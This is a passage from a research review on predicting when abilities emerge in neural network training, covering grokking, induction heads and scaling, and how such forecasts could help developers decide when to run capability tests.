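*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) tests the idea over the course of training, on a task where models must recall and continue earlier number sequences. Larger models learned to resume a sequence after fewer training examples, but most models did so at the same loss, about 0.065. The loss was about 0.02 higher for the smallest model, so the threshold depended somewhat on model size. Models learned to continue a resumed sequence at a higher loss, just above 0.1.

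### Fine-tuning smaller models

Researchers can use fine-tuning to estimate a threshold that no model has crossed yet. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) observe that a model at chance on a task may do better after fine-tuning on examples of it. Fine-tuned models therefore begin to improve at a higher pretraining loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. The more fine-tuning data they get, the higher that loss is.

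The method uses checkpoints of a small model and fine-tunes each on different amounts of data. For each amount D, the score is modelled as flat until the pretraining loss falls to a threshold E, and as a rising straight line after that. The threshold follows the fitted curve

E(D) = p × (log D)^q + r

Reducing D to the handful of examples in a prompt then gives the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

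Snell and colleagues fitted this curve to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the result against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. To see how far ahead the method works, they left out the later checkpoints. On GSM8K and the exam questions of MMLU, the method worked with checkpoints that had used about a quarter of the computation of the first model to rise above chance. On tests of common sense and grammar, it required checkpoints that had used about half the computation of the first such model.

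They also made one forecast that they could not check. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the programming problems in the APPS test. The method predicted improvement once the loss had fallen by another 0.15, which they estimated would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. An error of 0.1 in the loss, which counted as a success in the other tests, can therefore mean a large difference in model size.

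### Forecasts across model scale

Most forecasts of abilities concern larger models and not later moments in the same run. They are made before the large model is trained, but they require smaller ones that have been trained already. Recent work has also concentrated on scores that are rising, which are easier to extrapolate than the end of a plateau:

- *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) asks how large the small runs have to be. Formulas that predict a score directly from the amount of computation kept their error below 10 percent even with fairly small runs. Formulas that predict the loss first and then the score needed larger ones.
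- *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a successful forecast for a model with 7.4 billion parameters. Its loss and benchmark score both landed on curves fitted to runs with at most an eighth of the computation.
- *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to make the forecast. It uses the losses on individual tokens, because their average can hide changes that matter for a task, and outperformed standard curves based on average loss by 44 percent across 66 tasks. It also needs earlier accuracy scores, so it cannot work from the settings alone.

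Variation between random seeds limits forecasts across model sizes, just as it limits forecasts of when induction heads form. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, the addition models' scores fell into separate clusters, so performance improved smoothly with size for some seeds and suddenly for others. Baherwani and colleagues found that some of the smaller Pythia models never learned the repetition task, while others of the same size did. With 160 million parameters or more, all ten seeds learned it. For the smaller sizes, the settings alone can at best give a probability that the ability will appear.

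## Predicting a transition while training is under way

A forecast based only on a run's settings is the same for every random seed. Once training starts, researchers can measure the run's weights and update the forecast as training continues.

### Extrapolating exponential growth

Near a saddle point, the part of the weights that lies along the escape direction grows exponentially. If this component has size a and grows at rate r per step, it reaches a larger size a* after

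steps left = ln(a*/a)/r

For a = 0.001, a* = 0.5 and r = 0.02, this gives about 311 steps. Overestimating r by 10 percent lowers the forecast to 282 steps, and underestimating it by 10 percent raises it to 345. A 10 percent error in a changes the forecast by only about 5 steps, because a is inside the logarithm. The forecast improves as the jump approaches. When a has reached 0.1, only 80 steps are left, and a 10 percent error in r changes the forecast by about 8 steps.

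The formula predicts the transition somewhat too early even with perfect measurements, because growth slows as the output error shrinks. In the product model with a target of 1, a strength that starts at 0.001 and initially grows by 2 percent per step reaches half the target after 345 steps, while the formula predicts 311.

To use the formula, a forecaster has to know the direction in which the weights are growing. This growth is hard to detect from the total length of the weight vector. If the length is 10 and a component at right angles to the rest grows to 0.5, the length increases by only about 0.1 percent. The forecaster can find the direction from the Hessian if the loss has negative curvature along it, but not at a saddle where three or more layers have small weights.

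Random batches also move the component, which can hide its growth. If this noise hides any value below 0.03, the growth becomes visible only 141 steps before the jump, and estimating r takes up some of those steps. With two measurements 20 steps apart, each off by about 5 percent, the typical error in r is 18 percent. Waiting 50 steps between measurements reduces it to 7 percent.

Extrapolation fails more badly when the growth rate itself increases. In the earlier example of a saturated sigmoid unit, an output of 0.01 grows at a relative rate of 0.0097 per time unit. If that rate stayed constant, the output would take 403 time units to reach 0.5, but it actually takes 115. The output grows roughly in proportion to its square, so 1/output falls in nearly a straight line, and extrapolating that line gives an estimate of 98 time units. A forecaster needs to know the mechanism to choose the right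 curve.

### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists look for a different warning sign, called *critical slowing down*. Suppose a clear lake recovers from small disturbances at rate k. As nutrients build up, k falls towards zero, and at the tipping point the clear state is no longer stable. If k falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per day, recovery takes ten times as long. Under constant random disturbances, the variance of the lake's state also becomes ten times as large, and the correlation between one day and the next rises from 0.90 to 0.99.

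These signs have limits even in ecology. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, describe them as necessary but not sufficient, and note that they don't show when a transition will happen. A large shock or a fast change in conditions can also tip a system without slowing down first. Detecting the signs also takes a lot of data. For the Atlantic overturning circulation, *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* calculates that when 50 years of data are just enough to detect a rise in variance, detecting a rise in autocorrelation takes about 75 years.

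#### Whether leaving a saddle is a tipping point

Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross (2015), in *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*, argue that leaving a saddle differs from a transition in which a stable state loses its stability. The saddle is unstable in one direction from the start, and the system seems stable only because it has hardly moved in that direction yet.

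The product model confirms this. With a target of 1, the sum of the two weights grows at rate 1 − s, and a difference between them shrinks at the same rate, where s is the strength learned so far. When s is 0.01, the network still recovers from a disturbance to that difference at 99 percent of the original rate. Recovery falls to half the original rate only when s reaches 0.5, in the middle of the jump. Slower recovery would therefore give no warning during the plateau.

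Kuehn and colleagues instead fit the growth rate to the logarithm of the distance travelled, much like the extrapolation above, and raise an alarm when the rate exceeds a threshold. They tested this on measles records from 60 British cities between 1944 and 1966, counting an alarm as correct if an outbreak followed within two and a half months. The method did better than chance but was unreliable. It raised false alarms when the data window was short and missed most outbreaks when the window was long.

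One kind of jump in training does resemble a tipping point, because recovery from small displacements slows and variance rises before it. As sharpness rises towards the 2/η threshold, where training becomes unstable, each step multiplies a displacement along the sharpest direction by a factor closer to −1. At −0.99, a displacement takes 229 steps to shrink to a tenth of its size, about ten times as long as at −0.9. But the displacement changes sign at every step, so the correlation between neighbouring steps approaches −1, instead of +1 as it would before a typical tipping point.

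#### Measurements in networks

*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) finds critical slowing down in a simple classifier trained on very noisy data. Near a critical setting, the overfitting solution is almost stable, and the model can stay close to it for an arbitrarily long time before generalising. Because that setting is fixed within a run, the slowing explains why some runs take so long to generalise, but it doesn't provide a warning that grows stronger as the jump approaches.

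Other measurements, like Hong and Hong's vocabulary statistics, change only during the transition itself. In *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, Liu and Wang (2025) tracked correlations between units in a small network learning handwritten digits. Their measure of susceptibility, which in physics peaks at a phase transition, peaked around step 100, just as the correlations reorganised. The effect faded in larger networks.

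### Early signals for grokking

Grokking is a natural test for early signals because training accuracy is already perfect beforehand and can't be used to predict it. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to predict whether grokking would happen. They trained two-layer transformers on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Runs with stronger oscillations in the training loss during the first 400 steps tended to have high accuracy on new examples at step 10,000.

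This could save a lot of computation, but the evidence is that two maps of the settings look similar, with no false-alarm rate. Large learning rates also increased oscillations without causing grokking, and a run that had not generalised by step 10,000 might still have done so later.

#### Curvature

Xu's curvature measure, which compares the effect of two batches taken in each order, can serve as an alarm. The alarm goes off when the measure exceeds both ten times its starting level and a fixed minimum. In 12 runs on four arithmetic operations, the alarm went off 600 to 1,600 steps (1,117 on average) before accuracy on new pairs reached 90 percent. The runs reached that accuracy after about 1,900 to 3,400 steps.

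The measure grew far less on the two operations that the networks never learned, but it still passed ten times its starting level. Early in training, its curves for these operations overlapped with those for runs that later generalised. A threshold of 100 times the starting level would have separated the two groups, but it would have given a later warning, and Xu could identify it only in hindsight.

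*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* applies the same alarm to two other tasks. In SCAN, the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and in Dyck it counts open parentheses. The alarm came before generalisation in 11 of 12 successful SCAN runs and, according to the paper's list of runs, in all 15 successful Dyck runs. Only one run on each task failed to generalise, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

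The lead times look impressive, at up to 97 percent of the run. But an alarm that always comes near the start contains little information about timing, as pairs of runs with the same learning rate show:

| Task and learning rate | Alarm at step | Generalisation at step |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 |
| Dyck, 0.001 | 200 | 7,500 |
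| Dyck, 0.0001 | 13,500 | 29,000 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 |

The paper also fits a power law between lead time and the time of generalisation, which explains 99 percent of the variation on SCAN. Much of this fit follows from the definition of lead time as the time of generalisation minus the time of the alarm. If the alarm comes early, lead time and the time of generalisation are nearly equal.

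Another signal did not carry over to every task. On Dyck, as on modular arithmetic, the share of weight movement along a single direction began to fall before the network generalised, but on SCAN it was still rising afterwards.

#### Spectral entropy

In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) recorded the last hidden layer's vectors for a fixed set of inputs and measured how evenly the vectors' variance was spread over all directions, from 0 (all in one direction) to 1 (perfectly even). In all 10 transformer runs, this value fell below about 0.61 before accuracy reached 99 percent, by an average of 1,020 steps.

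A formula fitted to predict the time remaining gave forecasts 12,370 steps ahead on average. The 95 percent interval was plus or minus 6,000 steps, so a typical forecast would place generalisation between about 6,400 and 18,400 steps away. The threshold for another task was different, at 0.655. In fully connected networks, the measure collapsed but generalisation did not follow, so the same alarm would have been false.

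#### Scoring the forecasts

Howe argues that studies of early signals rarely evaluate them as forecasts, by measuring lead time at a fixed false-alarm rate and testing on new runs. Howe did this with 466 grokking runs. On new seeds, a forecaster that combined several measures had a median lead time of 10,400 steps, about 60 percent of the delay before generalisation. It raised no false alarms on runs that had learned the wrong structure.

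That forecaster failed when Howe changed the training procedure to control the size of the weights. A different signal, based on a spectrum, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but raised false alarms on new runs that never generalised. On one set of arithmetic tasks, no method kept false alarms below 5 percent. The runs that never generalised showed more apparent progress than the successful runs did before their jump.

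### Eigenvalues that separate from the noise

Researchers can also use spectral methods to look for a change without knowing its mechanism or using a test score. Before training, a weight matrix W is random, and the eigenvalues of W times its transpose fill a band whose edges can be predicted with random matrix theory. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) studies when training pushes an eigenvalue out of this band.

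Their solvable model is a single linear layer that learns a target matrix with one nonzero singular value, equal to 1. After t steps of size η, the random starting weights have shrunk to a fraction q = (1 − η)^t, and the target has been added with strength 1 − q. Take a square matrix with D columns whose starting entries have a standard deviation of g/√D. Their condition for an eigenvalue to leave the band then becomes 1 − q > gq, which first holds at

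t = ln(1 + g)/(−ln(1 − η))

For η = 0.01, that is 69 steps if g = 1 and 239 steps if g = 10. Anyone who knows the starting scale and the step size can calculate this time before training.

At this transition, the learned direction becomes distinguishable from the random starting weights, but the weights don't jump. They move fastest at the first step and then slow down steadily. For g = 1, the loss has already fallen by three quarters when the eigenvalue separates.

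In simulations, Park and colleagues saw similar separations in nonlinear networks and on real data, depending on the step size and the starting variance. This makes the spectrum a useful general monitor, but a separated eigenvalue shows only that the network has learned some direction, not which ability the direction serves or when that ability will appear.

### Forecasting all the weights

A more ambitious approach is to predict every weight. To speed up training, *Leap+Verify* (McEntire, 2026) predicts the weights some steps ahead and jumps to them if the prediction passes a check. The simplest version extends a straight line through the weights at the last two checkpoints, which are 50 steps apart.

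McEntire trained models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters on Wikipedia text for 2,000 steps, with five seeds each. Before predicting, the system compares the model's activations on 100 fixed sentences with those at the previous checkpoint. If they have changed too much, it classifies the stretch as chaotic and makes no prediction. This excluded 4 percent of checkpoints for the smaller model and 64 percent for the larger one. The chaotic stretch came early in training, so its share might be smaller in a longer run.

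The strict check requires the predicted weights to have a lower loss on held-out text than the current ones. At the checkpoints between the chaotic and stable stretches, straight-line predictions for the larger model passed as follows:

| Steps ahead | Predictions that lowered the loss |
|---|---|
| 5 | 37% |
| 25 | 23% |
| 50 | 18% |
| 100 | 6% |

A looser check accepts any loss within 5 percent of the current one. All the 5-step predictions passed it, but leaving the weights unchanged would pass too, so passing is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Extrapolating from Adam's running averages gave losses 100 to 10,000 times too high.

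Straight-line extrapolation is also unsuitable for predicting a jump. For the component at 0.001 that grows by 2 percent per step, a line through the last 50 steps predicts a size of 0.005 after 311 steps, but the true size is 0.5. The method works best when the weights change steadily, and they can appear to do so on a plateau before a jump.

Sensitivity to tiny changes in the weights also limits early forecasts. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image networks with identical starting weights and batches, then changed the weights of one by about one ten-millionth. In one architecture, a change made before about step 2,500 led the two networks to clearly different solutions, while later changes had far less effect. Forecasting individual weights early in training would therefore require almost impossible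 precision. The time of a jump may be easier to predict, because networks with many different sets of weights can jump at about the same time.

### Forecasts for language models

The strongest evidence that the timing of a transition can be predicted in language models comes from Howe's work on induction heads. Howe used the previous-token head as the warning sign because an induction head depends on it. Researchers have mainly used other tools, such as the local learning coefficient, to divide finished runs into stages.

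In the 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed, the alarm went off when attention to the previous token in the first layer reached 0.10. Induction appeared a median of 975 steps later, a lead of about 15 percent of the total time it took to appear. Across the runs, the alarms went off in almost the same order as induction appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The best threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

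Howe then predicted that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested this fixed window on new runs. The prediction was correct in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

The delay between the alarm and induction did not stay fixed when Howe changed the optimiser settings. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came after a fairly constant share of the steps before induction, about 84 percent. The revised rule predicts that induction will occur between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and it was correct in all five runs at a learning rate that Howe had not used before.

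#### False alarms

To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could not develop induction, either because the text contained no repetition or because the model had only one layer. None of these 21 runs raised an alarm. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 13 percent.

Howe also built a language in which the previous token helps predict the next one even without repetition. Previous-token heads therefore formed even in the 10 runs that could not develop induction, and all 10 triggered a false alarm. Requiring early signs of copying at the same time as previous-token attention removed all 10. In the runs that did acquire induction, this stricter rule gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

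These results concern small models and an ability whose mechanism researchers already understood. Public checkpoints of larger models support the same order of events, but not the timing. In OLMo-2, the previous-token head was present at 1 billion tokens, when the model could not yet copy repeated sequences. At the next checkpoint in Howe's analysis, at 21 billion tokens, the model could copy them.

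### What would be useful for deciding when to test a model

Barez and colleagues point out that if a dangerous ability can appear after a little more training, tests of an intermediate checkpoint give limited assurance about the final model. A forecast could help developers choose when to test, if it comes early enough for them to act.

The necessary lead time depends on the developer's procedures. Suppose the monitor takes a measurement every 500 steps, preparing and running the tests takes as long as 2,000 training steps, and deciding what to do takes another 1,000. The warning then has to come at least 3,500 steps before the earliest step at which the ability is forecast to appear. If Howe's revised rule held in a large model and the alarm came at step 84,000, the ability could appear as early as step 93,000, which would leave enough time. An alarm at step 10,000 might leave only 1,100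 steps, so the developer would have to pause training to finish the tests.

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what an alarm triggers. If a developer monitors 100 abilities, 5 of which will appear during the run, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent with no misses would produce 5 correct alarms and about 5 false ones. That is a good result if each alarm leads to an extra test, and even a rate of 20 percent, with 19 false alarms, might be acceptable. If each alarm stops an expensive training run, 5 false ones are probably too many.

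Missed abilities are more serious, because a developer who tests only after an alarm would not find them. Alarms should therefore supplement regular tests, not replace them, at least until the miss rate is known to be low. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a rule misses fewer than 5 percent of cases takes 59 runs in which the ability appears and the rule catches it every time. That many runs is feasible with small transformers but not with frontier models.
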